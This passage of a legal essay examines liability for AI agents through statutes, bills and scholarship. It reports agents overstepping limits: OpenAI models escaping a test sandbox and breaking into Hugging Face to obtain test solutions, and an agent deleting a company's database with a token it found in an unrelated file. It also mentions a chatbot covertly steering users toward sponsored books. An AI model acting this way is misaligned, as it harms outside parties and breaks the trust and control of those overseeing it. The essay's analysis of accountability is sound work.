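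Whether that is true depends on how one describes the instruction. OpenAI told its models to solve a hacking test, and breaking into Hugging Face was a way to get the solutions, so in that sense the models pursued the goal they had been given. But OpenAI had built a closed environment to keep them in, and nobody told them to leave it or to attack another company. OpenAI calls these actions "unintended". The company has an interest in saying so, but it had little reason to want its models to cheat on a test meant to measure their ability.

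Ferguson's description fits the PocketOS case even less well. Deleting a database was not a sensible way to finish a routine task, and Railway, which knew what had happened on the server, agreed that nobody had requested the deletion.

An audit trail can show which instruction started a task and which commands followed, but often not whether the instruction covered those commands, because that is a matter of interpretation. A manager who tells an assistant to "clear my Friday" usually means her calendar, but a log of her words can't prove that she didn't mean her files.

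Brinsa thinks access matters more than instructions. He argues that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. That correctly describes what the computers allowed, but PocketOS had left the access token the agent used in a file unrelated to the task. Being able to use the token didn't mean the agent had permission, just as a cleaner who finds the key to a safe in a drawer doesn't have the owner's permission to open it.

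Ferguson could drop his claim about instructions and still conclude that companies are responsible. OpenAI chose to run the test with fewer safeguards, and that choice can make it responsible even if nobody told the models to do what they did. Relying on the claim would weaken his position, because a company could then defend itself by proving that its agent had not followed instructions.

His remarks also don't specify which company he means. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026), who works for a training firm, points out that when a business uses an agent, its own staff often give the instruction. In the PocketOS case, this would make the company that lost its data responsible.

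Hennis also stresses that Ferguson was speaking at a conference, not announcing a rule. Soon afterwards, on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reportedly examines safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what access they granted and what limits they enforced.

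### Ferguson's dissent in Rytr

Two years before he spoke in Austin, Ferguson had used the idea of a tool to argue against holding an AI company, Rytr, liable. Rytr sold a writing service that could generate consumer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that Rytr offered more than 40 AI tools "with a variety of uses", from essays to song lyrics. According to Brinsa's summary, Ferguson held that the maker of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. SIIA, a software industry group, agreed in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), quoting a warning that the FTC's theory would also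 apply to the makers of word processors, typewriters and billboards.

Under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency did so because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know its users would break the law. The FTC also thought the order burdened innovation.

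The two positions are consistent if responsibility belongs to whoever directs the tool. In *Rytr* that would be a customer who ordered fake reviews, and in the Hugging Face incident it would be OpenAI, which ran its own models. In both cases, Ferguson can therefore reject the excuse that the software did it.

PocketOS doesn't fit either pattern, because nobody there set out to misuse the agent. Under the dissent's reasoning, Cursor and Anthropic could say they had supplied a product with many lawful uses and had no reason to expect this customer to misuse it. Under the Austin reasoning, attention would turn to PocketOS, which gave the instruction. A rental firm that lost its bookings might then have a claim against PocketOS but not against the larger companies that built the agent or carried out its command.

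That outcome would extend the dissent beyond what Ferguson had to decide. *Rytr* was about whether a maker is liable when its customers deceive people, while an agent that deletes a database may be a badly designed product. A maker that hears of several such deletions also has reason to expect more.

The FTC might have an easier case over advertising. On the day of his dissent, Ferguson supported the agency's action against DoNotPay, a company accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. If the agency found that such guardrails did not work as advertised, it could object to the promise without deciding whether an agent is a tool. But Cursor would surely point out that "can stop" is a weaker promise than "will stop".

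### The intent requirement in hacking law

If an OpenAI employee had knowingly broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions, she would probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that the same conduct by a human would be a felony.

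The difficulty is that the main hacking offence requires someone to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Applied to the Hugging Face incident, the argument that nobody committed the offence runs as follows:

1. Only a legal person can commit the offence.
2. That person must have intended the unauthorised access.
3. The models are not legal persons, whatever their internal workings resemble.
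4. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and did not intend the models to enter Hugging Face's systems.
5. Therefore nobody committed the offence.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agrees with Ferguson that what agents do is not independent of their creators. But he testified that criminal and civil hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to agents' conduct. The federal statute also lets some victims sue, but only over conduct that violates it. If the access was not intentional, Hugging Face could not sue for compensation under that statute either.

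Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, while current law holds nobody responsible (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

A prosecutor would attack the premise about OpenAI's staff. In *Bockhorst*, a 1972 insurance case, the court combined what one department knew with what another had done. That approach would not help the prosecutor much here, because on OpenAI's account no employee knew about the intrusion while it was happening. The case would be different if staff had watched the models enter an outside company's systems and let them continue, or if someone had told an agent to get a rival's data by any means necessary. A person who deliberately uses an agent to commit a burglary has the required intention, so treating the agent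 as a tool works well in a case against her.

The comparison with a human hacker can also mislead. A human who did what the models did would almost certainly have done it on purpose, which is a large part of why the law would punish her. A driver who carelessly hits a parked car has to pay for the damage but doesn't go to prison, even though smashing the car deliberately would be a crime, and nobody considers this a gap in the law. So when an AI agent causes an accident, whether someone has to pay for the damage matters more than whether someone can be punished.

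Still, treating every such intrusion as an accident would benefit companies that prefer not to know what their agents are doing, because if intent is required, a company where nobody watches the agent would have none. Legislatures can avoid this problem by writing rules like the one that binds a company to contracts its electronic agent makes, even if no individual there knew about them. The hacking statute has no similar rule for agents, though members of Congress have drafted new liability bills.

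### The reply from negligence

A negligence claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. She doesn't have to show that anyone intended harm. The careless act can come well before the harm. For OpenAI, it might be running a dangerous test with too few barriers, or letting the test go on after an alert. For Railway, it might be carrying out a program's deletion commands at once when it already delayed the same commands from people.

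This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could be liable. A court also doesn't have to decide what an agent is, because it can look at what the company did before the agent started. The more dangerous the activity, the more care a company has to take, and OpenAI was asking highly capable models to practise attacks.

But a claimant can lose for several reasons, most obviously because the harm was not foreseeable. OpenAI could point out that its models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face could answer that a company testing whether its models can find unknown flaws should expect them to find one. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not every detail, so Hugging Face's argument seems stronger on this point. The same argument is even stronger for incidents after July 2026, because developers now know about this one.

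Proving what reasonable care requires may be harder. Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable company would have taken, and there are few accepted standards for AI agents. The 48-hour delay is unusually good evidence because Railway used it on its own website and it cost customers little more than two extra days of storage.

The rental firms would face another obstacle, because American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, especially when the claimant has no contract or other close relationship with the defendant. A firm that lost a Saturday's business because its bookings disappeared has suffered mainly financial loss. It has a contract with PocketOS, but software contracts commonly limit what the seller has to pay, and PocketOS is a small company. The firms also eventually got their data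 back, which reduces what they could claim.

They would also need evidence that other companies hold. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because it had its own records and the expertise to analyse them. A car rental firm has neither and would have to obtain logs from PocketOS, Cursor and Railway. Subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal were in a similar position because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence about the software.

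These arguments may never be tested on the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and the companies are investigating the incident together.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) cites the law alongside the federal hacking statute in discussing who is liable when an agent causes harm. AB 316 writes into law the most useful part of the tool framing, which is that a company can't blame the machine. Unlike the standard argument, the law doesn't assume that the user is the one responsible.

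AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A claimant suing for negligence still has to prove a duty, a lack of reasonable care, causation and a loss the law recognises. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. AB 316 also can't change the intent requirement in a federal statute.

In practice, the forbidden defence can be hard to tell apart from a permitted one. Although a company cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what happened, and support this with evidence of how unpredictable the agent was. A judge would have to let the jury consider that evidence when deciding foreseeability, while making sure the company did not use it to blame the agent's autonomy.

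If one of the rental firms sued in California and persuaded the court that it could recover its losses, Cursor could blame Railway for carrying out the deletion without a delay. Railway could blame PocketOS for leaving a powerful token in a file, and PocketOS could reply that Cursor had advertised guardrails. AB 316 would allow all three arguments because each blames a company and not the agent, and the rental firm would still have to prove which company had been careless.

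## Rules proposed for AI that is neither a tool nor a person

Under AB 316, the victims of an AI agent must still prove that a company was careless. Several scholars and legislators want to help them by changing who is liable or what the victim has to prove. Most of these scholars and legislators accept that a machine can't pay damages, but they disagree about which assumptions of the tool framing to give up.

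The Trump administration sees little need for new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks would rather rely on existing liability law. She also reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. In earlier testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that courts may be slow to respond because they can decide only the case in front of them.

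### AI as a company's staff

Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company has to honour contracts that its representatives sign with its authority. These rules belong to agency law, which determines when one person is bound by or liable for what another does on their behalf. Schneier and his co-author, Nathan Sanders, would apply the same rules to AI. If a company would be liable for a human writer's errors, it should be liable when an AI system writes instead. They argue that any other rule would reward companies for replacing people with AI, because AI would be cheaper and would free them from responsibility for mistakes.

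This proposal drops the assumption that every act traces to someone's intention. A bakery is liable when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, although nobody at the bakery intended it. Similarly, the company that deploys an AI would pay for the harm whether or not it could have checked the AI's work. PocketOS would owe the rental firms what it would have owed if an employee had carelessly deleted the database, and could then try to recover the money from Cursor or Railway.

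However, agency law was made for agents who are people. An employer is normally liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, and a language model can't owe anyone a duty of care. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Employers can also avoid liability when an employee goes off on personal business, as when a driver takes the van to visit a friend. OpenAI might argue that its models did much the same when they left their test environment.

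Courts could address both problems by asking whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. They could also refuse to treat an AI system as having any business of its own, so that whatever it did with the company's access would count as the company's work. This is a good answer when a company uses AI to deal with its customers, because the company chose to put the system there. It is less satisfying for a small firm that rents an agent. An employer can train its staff and learn their weaknesses, but PocketOS did not help train the model and could not retrain it.

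Agency law could also hurt consumers when they are the principals. Schneier and Sanders mention a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. If the agent legally acts for the customer, the same rule that protects an airline's customers from its chatbot could make her pay for any purchase within the authority she appeared to give it.

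But human agents also owe duties to their principals, and Senator Mark Warner wants to extend this protection to users of AI. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, he would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put someone else's interests before their own. An agent that secretly steered its user towards sponsored books, as the chatbot in Salvi's experiment did, would fail that standard. The standard would not protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, because a fiduciary owes loyalty to the person it serves.

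### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way to judge what an AI system does without assuming it has a mind. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they point out that liability for defamation, copyright infringement and many crimes depends on what somebody knew or intended. If an AI system has no intentions, and nobody behind it intended the harm, a company could escape liability by using AI to do the work.

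Ayres and Balkin propose that courts use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person or company would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking. Courts could also presume that those who use an AI system intend its foreseeable results. Their guiding principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI system in place of a human. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would be liable, not the system itself.

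Ayres and Balkin therefore drop the assumption about intention but keep the connection to human responsibility. In a defamation case, the claimant would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable steps against false accusations or had ignored a complaint, but not that the developer knew a sentence was false.

Intent requirements often exist for good reasons. The actual malice rule, for example, protects people who criticise public figures and get something wrong in good faith. Criminal law treats a burglar differently from someone who enters the wrong house by mistake. Replacing intent with reasonableness everywhere would erase these distinctions. Ayres and Balkin's approach is easier to defend for compensation, which courts already award for carelessness, than for prison sentences.

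Courts would also have to decide what is reasonable for systems that make mistakes no competent person would make. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts examine how the system pursues goals in place of intent, how it predicts consequences in place of foresight, and what safeguards it has in place of a standard of care. Courts would then trace these features to the humans who produced them.

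In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted data. The request is poor evidence that the user intended to infringe copyright. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, a court could ask instead who built a system that would copy the data to complete its task, and who left out the safeguards. The answers may still be disputed, because an agent may pursue a goal because of its training, the deployer's standing instructions or the user's prompt.

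A pending lawsuit may help define reasonable care for developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues argue that, after so many published incidents, a company can't use an agent's unpredictability to show that harm was unforeseeable.

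Even a clear standard of care would leave some victims without compensation. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Under negligence, when every company has been careful and an agent still destroys something, the outsider bears the loss. Strict liability would shift it to a company.

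### Which company can prevent the accident?

Suppose a business uses an AI agent for a job that has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, and the accident would cost an outsider $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000. The developer can add a safeguard for $5,000 that cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent. The business can supervise the agent more closely for $3,000, but that cuts the chance only to 0.9 per cent.

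| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| User supervises | $3,000 | 0.9% | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Developer adds safeguard | $5,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $7,000 |

The best outcome is for only the developer to take its precaution. That leaves an expected loss of $2,000, so it would be wasteful for the user to spend $3,000 on supervision.

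If only the user is liable, she doesn't supervise the AI, because supervision would cost her $3,000 and save her only $1,000. The developer doesn't add its safeguard either, because that would cost it $5,000 and the $8,000 saving would go to someone else. The user now bears the loss instead of the outsider, but the chance of an accident stays at 1 per cent. If the developer is liable, it adds the safeguard, because spending $5,000 saves it $8,000.

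Negligence and strict liability would both lead the developer to add the safeguard. A common test in American negligence cases compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent, and by that test a developer that left out the safeguard would be careless. The outsider bears the remaining expected loss of $2,000 under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability. But negligence works this well only if a court can find out what the safeguard would have cost and achieved, and the developer holds most of that information.

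Defenders of user liability can reply that the market will pass the cost back to the developer. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining is free, people agree on the efficient precaution regardless of who is liable. A liable user would gain $8,000 from the safeguard. If the developer charged $6,000 extra for an agent that had it, she would be $2,000 better off and the developer would make a $1,000 profit. She could also demand a contract requiring the developer to reimburse her for accidents, which would give the developer its own reason to want the safeguard.

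This is a good reply when a large bank negotiates with a large developer. It fails when the buyer can't tell whether the safeguard works, because a rival can skip the safeguard, advertise the same safety and charge less. It also fails when the user couldn't pay for the accident. A business with only $100,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $1,000 and the safeguard is worth just $800 to it. Software raises a further problem because one safeguard may protect thousands of customers, each of whom would prefer the others to pay for it.

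Contracts can also move the cost to the wrong party. The *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says that developers use contracts to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller companies. The law might make the developer in the example liable while the developer's standard terms require the user to reimburse it. If the user could pay, the developer would again have no financial reason to add the safeguard.

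On these figures, the developer should be liable because it can prevent the accident most cheaply. If the user could reduce the risk by the same amount for $100 by moving a powerful token out of a file, it would be a mistake to hold only the developer liable. In real accidents, both could often have taken precautions, which is a reason to let courts divide liability between companies according to what each could have done.

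### Developer liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer must compensate a person injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, but the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage.

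The directive drops the assumption that the user is responsible for the result. It also weakens the assumption that one assessment of a product is enough, because courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer generally can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software updates under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

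An ordinary claimant would often find it too hard to prove a defect in a language model, so the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. By contrast, when subpostmasters were accused on evidence from Horizon, courts presumed that the system was working correctly.

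The directive covers much less than these rules suggest. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It covers medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss or damage to reputation. PocketOS, the rental firms and the Munich publisher could not have claimed under it.

Bad advice is a harder case. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt. The court held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product under the older directive. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such. A developer sued over a chatbot's dangerous answer would probably argue that the answer is like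 the column, while the injured user would argue that the defect lies in the software that generated it. American courts faced much the same dispute in *Garcia*.

### The American bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further than the EU. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The draft thus drops the assumption that the user is responsible for the result, and victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done.

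It fits the Hugging Face incident well. How it would apply to the PocketOS case depends largely on who counts as the developer, since Anthropic trained the model and Cursor built the agent around it.

Paul Ohm, the law professor who raised the intent problem in hacking law, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability partly by comparing frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which American courts have long imposed it because the danger remains even when people are careful. The comparison is plausible for a test in which models practise attacks but much weaker for a model that helps someone rewrite a letter, so a rule based on it would need to distinguish the two uses.

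Opponents fear that developers would have to pay for uses they can't control and would hold back useful products. At the hearing where Ohm testified, Senator Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep innovating and not fall behind China. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Trahan's supporters can answer that accidents cost the same whoever pays, so making victims pay keeps part of the cost of AI out of its price. If a product is worth using only when strangers pay for its accidents, selling less of it is a benefit. This answer is weaker if developers also have to pay for deliberate misuse by their customers, because they often can't prevent it and honest users would end up paying for it. Courts could reduce that problem by making misusers pay when they can be found and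 have the money.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy chose a narrower rule. Hawley, a Republican, said at the hearing that agents are "a product" and that those who make one recklessly should be responsible for the damage. The two senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, and a report in Taiwan by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main terms. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover both operators and developers:

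- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face both kinds of liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The bill would close much of the intent gap in hacking law, because a prosecutor would no longer have to show that a developer meant its agent to break in. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability. The remaining dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

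The bill's weakness is that a developer could go to prison over something it didn't know but should have. Murphy says executives may have to face jail because fines alone may not worry a very rich company. But a jury that knows how an incident ended could easily decide that someone should have seen it coming. The criminal part would be safer if it required proof of recklessness for developers as well, and Congress could keep the looser test for compensation.

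Because the bill deals only with hacking, it might have done nothing for PocketOS, whose agent used a valid token.

Other drafts treat AI more generally as a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes a bill that would let private claimants and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The Future of Life Institute's *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a bill that would void any contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability to another business.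 This would preserve the developer's incentive in the accident example, but it would also stop two well-informed companies from agreeing that the user should bear a risk she can easily control.

The RISE Act, a Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would do almost the opposite. It would make a developer immune from liability for errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information such as the product's known limitations and failure modes. A reckless developer would lose the immunity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of exchange a carrot, because the promise of immunity encourages companies to be open about their systems.

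The RISE Act puts the standard argument for treating AI as a tool into statutory form. It relies on professionals who know a product's limits to catch its errors, and the Pakistani trial gives reason to doubt that they can. Its defenders could reply that publishing failure modes would help hospitals choose products, even if doctors miss individual mistakes. That benefit is real, but Congress could require the same disclosures without taking away injured patients' claims.

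### Duties for the system itself

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents be built to obey the law and to refuse illegal orders, even from their own principals. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally commit crimes for whoever controlled them. A human employee might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that wasn't built to refuse would have no reason to hesitate. Making the principal liable might not help if the principal were hard to catch, unable to pay or protected by official immunity.

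Under the proposal, an AI agent could have legal duties without having rights or property, and people would still pay for any harm. This rejects the assumptions that a tool simply does what its user directs and that only legal persons can have legal duties. In practice, the duty would be a design requirement. Developers would train and test agents to comply with important laws, and legislators could forbid the use of agents that didn't, especially in government.

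The duty is meant to prevent unlawful acts, so it can be useful even though nobody can fine or imprison an agent that breaks it. The law can still punish a company that builds or runs a non-compliant agent. A more serious difficulty is that lawfulness often depends on facts the agent may get wrong. An agent that mistook a real company's server for part of a test could break into it without recognising that this was a crime. Deleting a customer's database by accident may not be a crime, so the duty might not have helped PocketOS.

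Nobody has yet shown that developers can make agents this reliable. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) list the article as legal analysis and label only two of the 21 works they reviewed as empirical or qualitative research. Even a reliable agent would need some rule for unjust laws, since a government could use perfectly obedient systems to enforce them.

Other scholars would give some systems a legal status between tool and person. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, score each system on its computing, its physical presence, its social relationships and its capacity to set goals, and then place it in one of three groups:

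1. "Confined actors", such as factory robots and diagnostic programs, would stay under stricter product liability.
2. "Socially-aware interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, would bring duties of care for their makers and deployers. They would also get limited rights, including protection against arbitrary deactivation.
3. Systems deeply integrated in all four ways would receive a qualified legal personhood, similar in purpose to a company's.

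The classification would change with use, which accommodates systems whose purpose changes. A home robot bought for cleaning could move to a higher group if it became an old person's main companion. But the scheme gives social relationships more weight than the ability to do damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had no body and few social relationships, so it would probably count as a confined actor, a group whose impact Ning and Ding describe as bounded. A right against deactivation could also delay someone who needed to stop a harmful system.

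### The case against personhood

The best-known objection to legal personhood for AI came in 2017 from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that the artificial persons themselves might be impossible to hold to account. For example, a company could set up its trading agent as a separate legal person with $50,000. If the agent wrongfully caused losses of $1 million, the victims could collect only $50,000 from it, while the company would keep any profits it had already taken out.

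Roman law allowed something similar. A slave could run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. The master was fully liable to creditors for deals he had ordered, but for other deals he was liable only up to the value of the fund. Traders could at least ask about the fund before dealing with the slave, whereas a company whose servers an AI agent broke into would have had no such chance.

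Supporters of personhood can answer that companies are artificial persons too, and that the law could require an AI system to carry enough insurance. This would protect victims, but legislators could require the developer or deployer to carry it instead, as they do with car owners. Personhood would then add little except a limit on what the people behind the system might have to pay. Some economists would welcome that limit, since limited liability encourages investment, but an AI company's shareholders already have it.

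Idaho's 2022 statute and Utah's 2024 law both deny personhood to AI. Idaho's provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". Ning and Ding regard the two laws as reactive and as a sign that legislators lack intermediate options. The laws seem to address a concern broader than AI, because Idaho's also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's has a similar list.

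These bans prevent a company from presenting its AI system as a separate person that should pay instead of the company. They don't establish whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay. They probably wouldn't prevent a state from requiring AI agents to follow the law, since O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal gives an agent duties without making it a person.
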